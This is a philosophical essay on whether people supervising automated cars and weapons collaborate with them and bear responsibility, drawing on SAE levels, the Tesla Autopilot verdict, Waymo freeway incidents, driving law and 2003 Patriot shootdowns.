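Nyholm recognises that several people set a car's goals. The passenger picks the shop, while designers and lawmakers decide how safely the car should drive and which rules it follows. But when he explains why the car collaborates, he describes a single authority who both sets the goals and supervises the car's performance. The human in Driver fits this description. In the crash behind Company, Google's test driver was part of the organisation that built and updated the car, so the organisation as a whole fits it too.

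If an ordinary customer has bought the car, no one person both chooses its destination and supervises it. The customer chooses the destination but leaves the supervision to the company, which doesn't care where the car goes. Nyholm discusses this case and says that the customer sets the end while the company determines the means. On his view, the car collaborates with the customer by carrying out the customer's travel plans, and with the company by helping it to provide a service. This preserves the claim that the car is collaborating with someone, but only by treating a single trip as two collaborations with different goals.

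### Updating software after the event

I also doubt that the company in Company supervises the trip at all. Nyholm counts its engineers as supervisors because they monitor the car's performance and "step in" by updating it. But an update that follows a crash cannot prevent that crash. Suppose a disciplinary panel watches a recording of Saturday's match on Monday and bans a player for a dangerous tackle. The panel did not referee the match, though it has authority over the player and may well influence how he tackles in future.

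Nyholm sees a clear parallel between Driver and the military robot whose commanders will stop using it if they are dissatisfied. But the human in Driver would intervene during the journey, while Nyholm does not say that the commanders could call off an attack already under way. If the robot fires on surrendering soldiers and the commanders withdraw it the next day, they have supervised its deployment but not the shooting.

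Nyholm could reply that it depends on which activity we mean. A company that runs thousands of cars for years is supervising the performance of its fleet, and an update in April is an intervention in the middle of that activity. This makes the company answerable for crashes that a prompt update would have prevented. If it knew in March that its cars misjudge buses and did nothing, it bears heavy responsibility when another car hits a bus in May.

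That still leaves the crash in March, before anyone knew about the fault. The company may be responsible for that crash too, if it tested the car badly before selling it. But it would then be responsible as the car's designer, whether or not anybody at the company was watching. I suspect much of the intuitive appeal of Nyholm's verdict about Company comes from the engineers having built the car.

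### From collaboration to responsibility

Nyholm moves from collaboration to responsibility by imagining an adult and a child robbing a bank together. The robbery is the adult's idea. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would start giving orders if necessary. The adult is clearly the responsible one, despite doing less. Nyholm thinks we should likewise treat the passenger as responsible for what the car does, since the passenger initiates and supervises it. Köhler agrees that the adult is responsible for the robbery but explains why differently.

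The robbery shows that someone can be responsible for what another agent physically carries out. But the adult wanted the bank to be robbed, whereas nobody in an automated car wants it to hit a bus. A closer comparison would be a child who is raking leaves on her father's instructions, swings the rake and injures a playmate. By Nyholm's test, she and her father were collaborating, with him in charge. Whether he is to blame depends on other things, such as whether the rake was too big for her, whether she had already been swinging it about, and whether he was looking at his phone. If he was careful, he may not be to blame at all. The fact that they were collaborating settles who is responsible for the raking but not for the injury.

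Sparrow's aircraft is an even harder case because it deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, which the officer didn't want. Suppose the adult told the child only to frighten the cashier, but she shot him. We would still blame the adult, but largely because he had given a child a gun and taken her to rob a bank. An officer who sends a well-tested weapon on a lawful mission has done nothing comparable.

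Nyholm does not claim that collaboration settles who is *most* responsible. To find that out, he suggests asking the following questions about a car, and almost the same ones about a military robot:

- Who is supervising and controlling it?
- Who can start it, take it over, or at least stop it?
- Whose preferences does its driving style follow?
- Who is in the better position to observe how it behaves?
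- Who understands how it works, at least in broad outline?

He adds that ownership and people's roles matter, because we can be responsible for things we don't directly control. These questions would be just as sensible if we were investigating an accident with a crane. None of them is about whether anyone was acting together with the machine, so someone could accept the whole list and still reject the claim about collaboration.

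Nyholm admits that his account has limits. If a military robot magically appeared on a battlefield and joined the fighting, there might be a genuine responsibility gap. There might also be one if humans lost control of an advanced robot. In that case, we could no longer see the robot as collaborating with them. He thinks these possibilities should not shape our view of machines we can control and update, and that we should build only such machines for driving and fighting.

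But the runaway robot differs from the one that came from nowhere, because somebody deployed it. If they knew it might escape their control, they resemble the owner of the dangerous randomising equipment, whom Nyholm does hold responsible. So he may be conceding more than he needs to.

Runaway machines also raise a problem about timing. Suppose a car stops responding to its brake pedal and steering wheel three seconds before it hits a cyclist. If collaboration requires control, the car and its driver stopped collaborating when the controls failed. It is hard to say what the car was doing after that, since Nyholm's closing table classes automated cars as incapable of individual agency. And if the driver's responsibility depended on the collaboration, it would have ended at the same moment. Nyholm could reply that we should look at the whole journey instead of each second. More simply, he could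 answer as he does about the randomising equipment, by appealing to the owner's choice to use it without mentioning collaboration.

### Two collaborations in one car

De Jong agrees with Nyholm that automated cars don't act independently of humans, but thinks this doesn't remove the worry about responsibility gaps. One person might be able to stop the car, another might be able to update it, and a third might be best placed to observe it, while the car drives the way a fourth prefers. Nyholm's questions would then point to four different people, and he doesn't explain how to choose between them.

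De Jong's main example is a customer who owns a car that the company updates. The car is part of a "driver-car" collaboration and a "programmer-car" collaboration, each with its own goals. The driver and the programmers don't share a chain of command, and their interests may conflict. If the car crashes halfway to the grocery store just because of where it was at that moment, should we blame the person who chose the store or the person behind the navigation software? The bank robbery was easy to judge because only one adult was in charge. It would have been harder if the adult had chosen the bank but a stranger who knew nothing about the robbery had taught the child to shoot.

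This is a serious objection to Nyholm's method. He wants to use theories of collaboration within a hierarchy. These may well explain how responsibility is divided between a commander and a subordinate, but not how to divide it between people at the top of two separate hierarchies who share a subordinate. Nyholm concedes in his original article that such cases are very difficult, and doesn't try to resolve them. But he assumes there is some responsibility to divide, and de Jong doubts that there always is.

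De Jong also draws on Danaher's discussion of command responsibility, the idea that those in charge should answer for whatever the machine does. If the law always held a company's senior managers responsible, people might think it unfair to blame them fully for a crash they could hardly have anticipated, but if it made exceptions, there might be very little blame for a serious harm. Nyholm's approach seems to avoid this by spreading the blame among everyone involved. De Jong replies that many small shares of blame may not add up to the right amount, and that it may be impossible to trace who contributed what, especially if several loosely connected groups wrote the software.

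Harms don't seem to come with a fixed amount of blame to be divided among those responsible, as the point about adding up assumes. Two people who plan a murder together can both be fully to blame for it, and several people who were each slightly careless may cause a death for which nobody deserves severe punishment. The victim's relatives may find that hard to accept. Danaher calls this mismatch a retribution gap, but de Jong takes no position on whether such feelings are justified. Tracing contributions is difficult, but this is partly a problem of evidence, since we may be unable to find out which programmer was negligent even though one of them was.

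Dividing up the supervisor's job can cause a deeper problem. Buddeberg (2026) argues in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* that to oversee an AI system's decisions and take responsibility for them, a person must understand the system well enough to follow its decisions, be able to weigh the moral and legal considerations, and have enough time to do so. The engineers might understand the car but be unable to intervene during the trip, while the passenger can intervene but doesn't know why the car is slowing down. Together they may meet all of Buddeberg's conditions, though neither does alone. Nyholm's questions would identify both as candidates for responsibility, even though perhaps neither could take responsibility for that particular decision. We might still blame the company for putting a car on the road under this arrangement.

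### Nyholm's later work

Nyholm kept the main idea in his book *Humans and Robots* (2020). According to Sand's (2020) review of the book, *Sven Nyholm*, Nyholm again uses the comparison with parents and children and distinguishes several types of human-robot collaboration. He looks for the responsible humans by asking who supervises the technology, who switches it on and who understands it. Sand finds this a convincing case against treating robot agency as all or nothing.

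Morales (2023), in *A Review of Humans and Robots*, reports that the book also describes robots as capable of initiating actions. This can be consistent with the earlier argument, in which humans do the initiating, if "initiating" in that argument means setting the overall goal and not just starting some piece of behaviour. For example, a car can initiate a lane change on a journey that its passenger initiated.

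Sand reports that, in the book, Nyholm also doubts whether we can always say clearly if a robot is an agent. Nyholm treats this as a normative question connected with how we allocate responsibility, and recommends that we look for acceptable ways to interpret robots as agents of some sort. Sand asks what we should do if the only acceptable interpretation is that a robot is not an agent. The 2017 argument starts from the car's agency and ends with human responsibility, so it may also be partly circular if our views about responsibility help decide whether the car is an agent.

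In a more critical review, *Humans and Robots*, Durt (2022) says that readers who know the debate will learn little new from the book and recommends Nyholm's later papers to them. Of those papers, the 2022 article on control comes closest to answering de Jong. Nyholm divides control into five aspects: whether something follows your wishes or instructions, how well you understand it, whether you can monitor it, whether you can intervene, and whether you can change, update or stop it. These are close to the questions he asked in 2017, though he now lists intervening separately from updating.

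Citing de Jong, Nyholm says that these aspects may be spread across different people. Many people might have a little control over an AI system without anyone having much, and they might not belong to a well-run organisation with a clear division of responsibilities. This is the situation de Jong described, and Nyholm accepts that it occurs but does not say who would be responsible. In *The Future of Human Responsibility* (2025), he still treats the existence of responsibility gaps as an open question and considers gaps in praise as well as blame.

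In the 2022 article, Nyholm also suggests a different view, that we could see the agency of some AI systems as an extension of our own, so that we act *through* them. Unlike a hammer or a frying pan, such a system would pursue goals and respond to its surroundings, but the goals would be ours. Organisations such as hospitals and police forces could extend their agency in the same way. Keeping the system under control would then be a form of self-control, and losing control of it would be a bit like losing control of a car after drinking too much.

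Nyholm makes this comparison to explain why losing control can be undignified, but it also has implications for blame. Drunk drivers are responsible for their crashes even though they have lost control, so people might also be responsible for some of the runaway machines that he set aside in his earlier article.

Nyholm presents extended agency as one possibility and does not say he has given up the idea of collaboration, but the two are hard to combine. Collaboration takes at least two agents who each do something, whereas a person acting through a machine is a single agent whose reach the machine extends. It is also hard to see much difference between a passenger who gets to the shop by acting through a car and one who simply uses the car to get there.

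## What supervising an automated car involves

Nyholm imagines a supervisor who watches the car, can stop it or take over, and would do so if necessary. Whether people in real cars fit this description depends partly on how much of the driving the car does. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of automation. At Level 0 the human does all the driving, and at Level 5 the car can drive itself wherever a human could.

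The standard uses "supervise" more narrowly than Nyholm does, applying it only to a driver using a Level 1 system, which either steers or controls the speed, or a Level 2 system, which does both. The driver supervises by monitoring the system, responding when it acts inappropriately, and doing the rest of the driving, including looking out for hazards. From Level 3 upwards, the car does all the driving and monitors its own performance, so nobody supervises it in this sense.

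| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is meant to watch the road | The driver | The car | The car |
| What the person inside must do | Watch continuously and correct the car | Take over if the car asks, or if something has obviously broken | Nothing |
| If that person asks the car to hand over or stop | It hands over at once | It hands over at once | It may delay |
| Who chooses the destination | The driver | The person in the driver's seat | The passenger, within the area the company serves |

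By Nyholm's test, a person in any of these cars sets its goal. But the standard doesn't count choosing a destination as part of driving, which consists of steering, controlling speed, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It classes someone who tells a robotaxi to go to the station as a passenger, who has "no role in the operation of that vehicle".

A Level 2 driver looks more like a participant, since supervising the system is part of the driver's job. This helps Nyholm, whose example of a traveller supervising a car in autopilot mode fits Level 2. But a driver who steers while adaptive cruise control keeps the distance to the car in front also splits the driving with a machine, and few people would say the two were acting together.

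The levels also describe what people are supposed to do, not what they do. SAE International notes that a driver who stops monitoring the road still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it". A car can therefore be at Level 2, where somebody ought to be supervising it, even when nobody is.

### The driver who has to keep watching

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the crash that followed. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator to reach 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing next to it. Naibel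 Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was badly injured.

McGee could have prevented the crash, but he wasn't watching. He would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is about eleven seconds at 62 mph. The brake and steering wheel worked, so he could have stopped the car or taken over from it, and he said that nothing had kept him from acting.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it didn't brake or warn the driver about any of them. About a minute earlier, it had displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 150 feet away. It gave a visual alert, which was no use to the driver because he was looking at the floor.

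McGee's beliefs about his role were inconsistent in a way that is probably common. He understood that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that noticing stop signs was his job. But he also testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. A driver can sincerely accept that he is responsible for watching the road and still rely on the car to avoid hazards he doesn't see.

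In three months with the car, the driver had accumulated 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, many of them less than ten minutes apart. After a strikeout he would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and continue with Autopilot on. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla's system had recorded good evidence that he was supervising it badly, but its response hardly inconvenienced him.

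*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), a test-track study by Trent Victor and colleagues, shows more about drivers in general than one careless driver does, because its drivers were mostly doing what they had been told. They supervised a highly reliable automated car for half an hour as it followed another vehicle. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a bag of rubbish that the automated car would not avoid. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers hit the obstacle while looking at it, although some had been explicitly told about the system's limits.

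This is a more serious problem for Nyholm's supervisor than a driver hunting for a phone, because better attention monitoring would not fix it. The drivers saw the obstacle but apparently expected the car to deal with it, and realised too late that it wouldn't. To be able to intervene, a supervisor has to watch the road and also judge when the car is about to make a mistake, which is hard because, until the last moment, a car that usually brakes late looks the same as one that isn't going to brake at all.

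### Why better cars get worse supervisors

Watching becomes harder as the car improves. If a system makes a dangerous mistake every 100 hours, someone who drives for an hour a day will see it fail about once every three months, which is often enough to keep them wary and give them some practice at intervening. With a system that makes one every 10,000 hours, the same driver would wait about 27 years for a failure. Each uneventful journey gives the driver more reason to think that watching is a waste of effort, since it wasn't needed on that journey.

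The better system may still be safer overall. If the driver of the worse car catches 90 per cent of its mistakes, one gets through every 1,000 hours, whereas if the driver of the better car catches only 20 per cent, one gets through every 12,500 hours. These numbers are invented, but they show how a car can become much safer while its supervisor becomes much less useful. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's doubt about the duty to intervene is strongest for the cars we most want on the road.

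Measures to keep drivers involved, such as cameras that track their eyes or systems that switch off when drivers look away for too long, can make people look at the road. If Victor and colleagues are right, these measures are less effective at making people expect a failure they have never seen.

### How a jury divided the fault

Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found him 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant. Tesla owed $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It was the first federal jury verdict about a fatal crash involving Autopilot.

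McGee's admission that he had driven unsafely was not enough to end the case. The judge wrote before the trial that it did not by itself put all the blame on him, partly because he had counted on Autopilot to prevent a crash (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). The plaintiffs' main complaints about the design were that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't meant for and did too little to keep them attentive. The owner's manual restricted Autopilot's steering function to highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on a two-lane rural road.

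The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, so the percentages may change. The appeal was still pending in July, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla and a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the court to throw out the award (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026).

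The verdict shows that a court can divide responsibility between a supervising driver and a manufacturer, the kind of division de Jong thought Nyholm's method could not make. But the jury could reach its answer by asking whether McGee had driven carelessly and whether Tesla had sold a defective product without adequate warnings. It didn't divide responsibility by asking who was collaborating with whom. The jury held Tesla responsible for how it had designed and sold the car, not for failing to supervise that trip.

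The punitive damages are relevant to Danaher's worry that robots will leave people with nobody to punish. This jury evidently thought there was somebody, though a company that overstates what its product can do is easier to punish than one that has taken every reasonable precaution.

### Waiting for the car to ask

At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat doesn't have to watch the road. SAE International calls this person a fallback-ready user, who must be qualified to drive and "receptive" to requests from the car and to obvious mechanical failures. SAE distinguishes being receptive from monitoring with the example that you can notice a fire alarm going off without having been monitoring it. Likewise, a fallback-ready user should notice a burst tyre that pulls the car to one side, but doesn't have to notice that a wing mirror has lost its glass.

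A fallback-ready user resembles an on-call doctor asleep down the corridor from the ward. The doctor can take over a patient's treatment, and has a duty to do so when the nurse rings. Until then, it would be odd to say that the doctor is watching the nurse, and at least as odd to say that they are treating the patient together. This changes when the nurse rings. Similarly, in the standard's terminology, a fallback-ready user who takes over becomes a driver.

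The arrangement works only if the person can resume driving in time. A Level 3 system keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after it signals the person to take over. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017) tested 26 drivers on a simulated motorway at 70 mph, sometimes while they were reading. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control. There was no emergency and they could take as long as they liked, so the longest times don't show that anybody would have crashed. But they suggest that "several seconds" would feel comfortable to some people and rushed to others. Even with their hands back on the wheel, drivers still have to work out what the traffic is doing.

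Failures that the car doesn't detect are a bigger problem. A Level 3 car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one won't prompt the person inside to take over, because its software hasn't detected anything wrong. That person isn't expected to be watching the road and so has no particular reason to look up. The human in a Level 3 car is a backup for the failures the car can detect, while the human in a Level 2 car is supposed to be a backup for those it can't detect as well.

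For Nyholm, a Level 3 car may therefore be a supervised agent only part of the time. The person using it can stop it and take over, but may not be watching it. If watching is essential to supervision, the car stops being supervised whenever its user reads a newspaper. If watching isn't essential, an adult asleep next door with the baby monitor on is supervising the baby. That seems like a stretch, though parents sometimes describe it that way.

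### Driverless cars and remote staff

A robotaxi passenger can ask to stop, but the car may delay for a good reason, such as being in the middle lane of a motorway. The people who can help the car are elsewhere, and SAE International distinguishes two roles for them. A remote driver brakes and steers the car in real time. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice when it can't manage a situation, but the car still does all the driving.

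In one of the standard's examples, a car reaches unexpected roadworks and reports that it cannot get past. The remote assistant draws a path around them, and the car follows it. In another, a car stops for an object in its lane. The assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to continue. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, described its remote staff similarly in 2024. They answer questions from the car and can suggest a path, while the car's software stays in control.

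This arrangement has recently had problems at roadworks. Three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 on 5 November 2026 (the date is from Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In another incident, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's cars from freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones despite corrective actions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo replied that on Highway 101 nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, and the California halt was its second on freeways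 there that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

A remote assistant would in principle be good at this kind of problem, because a person looking at a row of cones can usually tell which side traffic is meant to use. But remote assistance is "event-driven", which means that something has to prompt it, normally the car's own difficulty, such as when it stops because it can't interpret the cones. If the car misreads the cones without detecting a problem, it may drive between them and into the closure before anyone is asked to help. Constant monitoring by a person who could brake remotely might prevent this, but it would bring back the problem of keeping someone alert for a rare failure, and that person would also have to rely on a video link.

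The entry of three cars into one closure also shows how a fleet differs from a group of human drivers. The cars run the same software, so a mistake by one is likely to recur in the others. This is a reason to intervene across the whole fleet, as both the department and Waymo did. Waymo also knew before 5 November that its cars had a problem with construction zones, so it bears more responsibility for these incursions than for the first.

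The department is an awkward case for a loose definition of supervision. It sets rules for the cars, monitors how they behave, and can take them off the road, as it showed in November. If a company supervises its cars by monitoring and updating them, the department seems to be supervising them too. Yet nobody would say that the department was driving people to San Francisco airport. Nyholm can avoid this conclusion because the department doesn't choose the cars' destinations, but then his argument depends almost entirely on who chooses the destination, rather than on supervision.

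A remote assistant also sets goals of a kind, since the standard allows the assistant to give the car "revised goals", such as a path for the next hundred metres. The assistant comes closest to working with the car, because they solve a problem that neither could easily have solved alone. Any collaboration in a driverless car probably happens in these short exchanges and not in the rest of the trip.

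### What the law calls the person in the seat

Legislators do not all use the same term for someone who supervises an automated car rather than driving it or just riding in it. Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, someone who switches on an automated driving function is still the driver, even when not steering by hand. The driver may turn away from the traffic, but must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system prompts them to or when obvious circumstances require it.

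Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls a person in much the same position a "user-in-charge". If the car is authorised to drive itself, the user-in-charge commits no offence through the way it drives. An "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer, is responsible for its driving instead. The immunity ends if the car signals that the user must take over and the time allowed runs out. The user keeps some of a driver's other duties throughout, such as having insurance. In 2025 the government said it expected the whole scheme to be in force in the second half of 2027.

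Two people could therefore be reading the same newspaper in identical cars, and one would legally be driving while the other would not. They are surely performing the same action. They differ in whether they must answer for the driving, and the two countries settled that by deciding who should carry the risk, not by discovering who was really acting.

Under the British Act, a car travels autonomously only if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the car or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". This definition excludes closely supervised cars, so a Tesla under McGee's supervision would not be self-driving, and he would simply be its driver. Nyholm, by contrast, thinks the typical self-driving car is supervised.

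German law requires a natural person to provide "technical supervision" for cars without a driver. This person can deactivate the car and approve manoeuvres it proposes, and must do so when the car signals the need, but doesn't have to watch the journey continuously. The German legislature calls this "supervision", although SAE International refuses to use the word for this kind of standby role. The car must also be able to reject a manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people, and to bring itself to a safe stop. Nyholm's label leaves out this limit on the car's deference. Britain gives the corresponding job to a licensed operator, which can be a company, so no particular person has to be responsible for looking after the car.

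### Feeling in control

One might try to settle whether supervisors are acting by asking them. Psychologists study the sense of agency, which is the experience of controlling one's own actions and their effects. They measure it with questionnaires, or indirectly through phenomena that tend to accompany it.

Automation often weakens people's sense of agency, but not always. *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control* (Tiebosch, 2024) reviews experiments in which it persists or even grows when a machine takes over some control. In one, by Wen and colleagues, people used keys to move a dot to a target. They felt more in control when the computer ignored their mistaken key presses, even though it carried out fewer of their commands. Tiebosch concludes that people keep their sense of agency if the machine does what they ultimately want and does it well.

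If this carries over to cars, a passenger may feel a lot of agency while the car drives smoothly to the right shop, and may lose that feeling when it takes a wrong turn. But an experiment with dots on a screen lasts minutes and keeps the participant busy, so it provides little evidence about someone who has been sitting idle for an hour.

The sense of agency would not be good evidence of acting together in any case. It concerns whether *I* brought something about, and a carpenter can feel it strongly when using a chisel. A violinist at the back of an orchestra may feel almost no control over how the symphony sounds but is still playing it with the others. The feeling can also be wrong, as when people press a "close door" button that isn't connected to anything and feel that they closed the door. A passenger's report that "we" drove to the shop would be more relevant, since it might show how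 the passenger thinks of the car, but people also say "we" about themselves and their boats.

Tiebosch uses these experiments to support Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's theory of "meaningful human control". The theory has two conditions: the system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to a person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. One proposed rule is that a machine should follow someone's immediate wish only if it doesn't conflict with their more general aims. McGee's immediate wish was to go faster, but his more general aims presumably included not killing anyone. A car that followed the rule might not have let him approach a stop sign at 62 mph. He would then have had less control over the car in the ordinary sense, but more meaningful human control as the theory defines it.

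### Whom onlookers blame

Another approach is to ask observers whom they blame. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, gave people descriptions of crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. If only one had made an error, people mostly blamed that one. If both had, people blamed the human more than the machine. The Miami jury's split of the blame points in the same direction, although the jury was judging a manufacturer rather than a car and had heard the evidence from a full trial.

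*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) varies the human's role more systematically, though in a hospital rather than on the road. In its first experiment, 260 people read about an AI system that wrongly gave low priority to a patient, who then died. A nurse either had to approve each of the system's decisions, could intervene when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. The second role is closest to that of a Level 2 driver. Participants rated the nurse's responsibility very similarly in the first two versions, but very differently when she had no control. They rated the AI system's responsibility practically the same in all three.

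A further experiment with 520 people varied whether the system satisfied Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions. This made no detectable difference to how responsible people thought the nurse or the system was. It did affect their ratings of the hospital's IT staff and board, with bad design moving blame up the hierarchy. However, the effect explained only about 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in those ratings.

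These results suggest that people care whether a supervisor could have stepped in, and much less about the exact procedure. They don't suggest that people see the supervisor as the machine's partner. Participants also rated the responsibility of a hospital board that never met the patient. Holding the board partly responsible doesn't imply that it was assessing patients alongside the AI. People can be blamed because they were negligent, had authority or designed the system, as well as because they took part, so no pattern of blame could show by itself that a driver and a car were acting together. To find out whether people think they were, an experimenter would have to ask directly, preferably about an ordinary journey on which nothing went wrong.

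## What supervising an automated weapon involves

The driver of an automated car has to notice when the car is about to make a mistake. The operator of an automated weapon has to do the same, but often has less time and faces an enemy who is trying to fool both the operator and the weapon. Official rules about such weapons mostly depend on who selects the target of each attack.

### Who selects the target

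The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can, once activated, "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning an operator can step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

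| | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised autonomous | Other autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the target | An operator | The weapon | The weapon |
| Can an operator stop an attack? | Not necessarily | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Example | A homing missile fired at a chosen tank | A Patriot air-defence battery in automatic mode | The Israeli Harpy drone, which hunts for radars |
| Do senior officials have to approve it? | No | Yes, except mainly for defence against fast or massed attacks | Yes, with a narrow exception for non-lethal weapons |

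The "semi-autonomous" class includes "fire and forget" missiles, although its name suggests the closest supervision. The operator chooses the target, such as a tank, but may then be unable to call the missile back. With an operator-supervised weapon, the operator can stop the attack but did not choose the target. Nyholm's collaboration needs a human who both sets the goal and supervises. Supervision is weak in the first case, and goal-setting is weak in the second. Nyholm could reply that the operator of a Patriot battery still sets its goal in general terms, such as protecting an airbase, much as a passenger can ask a car for the nearest petrol station. That seems fair, but which aircraft a missile hits matters far more than which petrol station a car stops at.

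A weapon's class can depend on how people use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The Altius can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself while an operator watches. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to approve each attack, which would make the drone semi-autonomous in practice.

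The boundary between the classes is also vague. A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a swarm of drones is sent to attack such a formation, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for tanks that might have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether they are still attacking targets that a person selected.

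For all these weapons, the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A Pentagon official nevertheless said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, a human operator had always been "in the loop". The department's policy had never used that phrase, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which the think tank CSIS published before the 2023 revision. The revised directive doesn't use it either.

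These definitions may soon change. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). That deadline passed in early September, but Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, still treated the 2023 version as current on 23 September. No replacement seems to have come out since.

The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. In one of Nyholm's military cases, a robot's designers keep modifying it to suit its officers. Under this policy they could still do so with the government's approval, but they would have much less independent power over the robot than Waymo has over its cars.

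### A Patriot battery, step by step

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Long before an attack, its designers write the criteria its software uses to classify objects in the sky. Commanders then decide what each battery will protect and which mode it will be in. In semi-automatic mode, the crew must order each launch, while in automatic mode the battery launches by itself unless the crew stops it. Automatic mode is for missile attacks too fast or too large for people to handle one decision at a time.

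When the radar detects an object, the software tracks it and compares its speed, height and path with the criteria. The system also sends a coded radio signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. It then classifies the object and shows the result as a symbol on a screen. The crew, who sit in a closed vehicle, see the symbol and some figures but not the object itself. If the symbol means "hostile missile" and the battery is in automatic mode, the crew have until the launch to overrule the system.

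Suppose a missile travelling at 1.5 kilometres per second comes into view 90 kilometres away. It will arrive in a minute. If the software takes 10 seconds to classify the missile and the battery has to fire 20 seconds before it arrives, the crew have 30 seconds. These figures are illustrative, but 30 seconds is enough time to radio another unit and ask about friendly aircraft, and not much else.

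Overruling an automated weapon is also riskier than overruling an automated car. A driver who brakes unnecessarily usually just annoys the person behind. If a Patriot crew hold fire and the missile turns out to be real, the missile may kill the people they are there to protect.

### Two shootdowns in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March 2003, and both of its crew died. According to a summary of the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, the Patriot software had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the battery's crew believed it was coming for them. Designers had based the classification criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles around the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The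 Tornado did not answer the coded signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because of a power failure on board.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. They were watching, they could have refrained, and they were following their rules of engagement. But they had no good way to tell that the symbol was wrong. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

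The crew met Nyholm's definition of supervisors, but almost everything they knew about the situation came from the machine they supervised. The drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiment could at least see the obstacle through the windscreen.

The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, shot down on 2 April, and its pilot also died. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes how a false missile track appeared on the screens and an officer ordered the battery to bring its launchers from standby to ready. The officer meant to prepare for a launch, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The order triggered the shot even though nobody had decided to fire. The officer intentionally readied the launchers without intentionally firing them, just as someone can intentionally flip a switch without intending to wake a sleeping child.

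The Defense Science Board, whose advice to commanders Nyholm quotes, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It noted that the system operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust it, an arrangement that makes sense under heavy missile attack. But in this war Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. A crew that trusted every alarm would then have been wrong nearly a third of the time, even though the software classified 99.99 per cent of friendly flights correctly.

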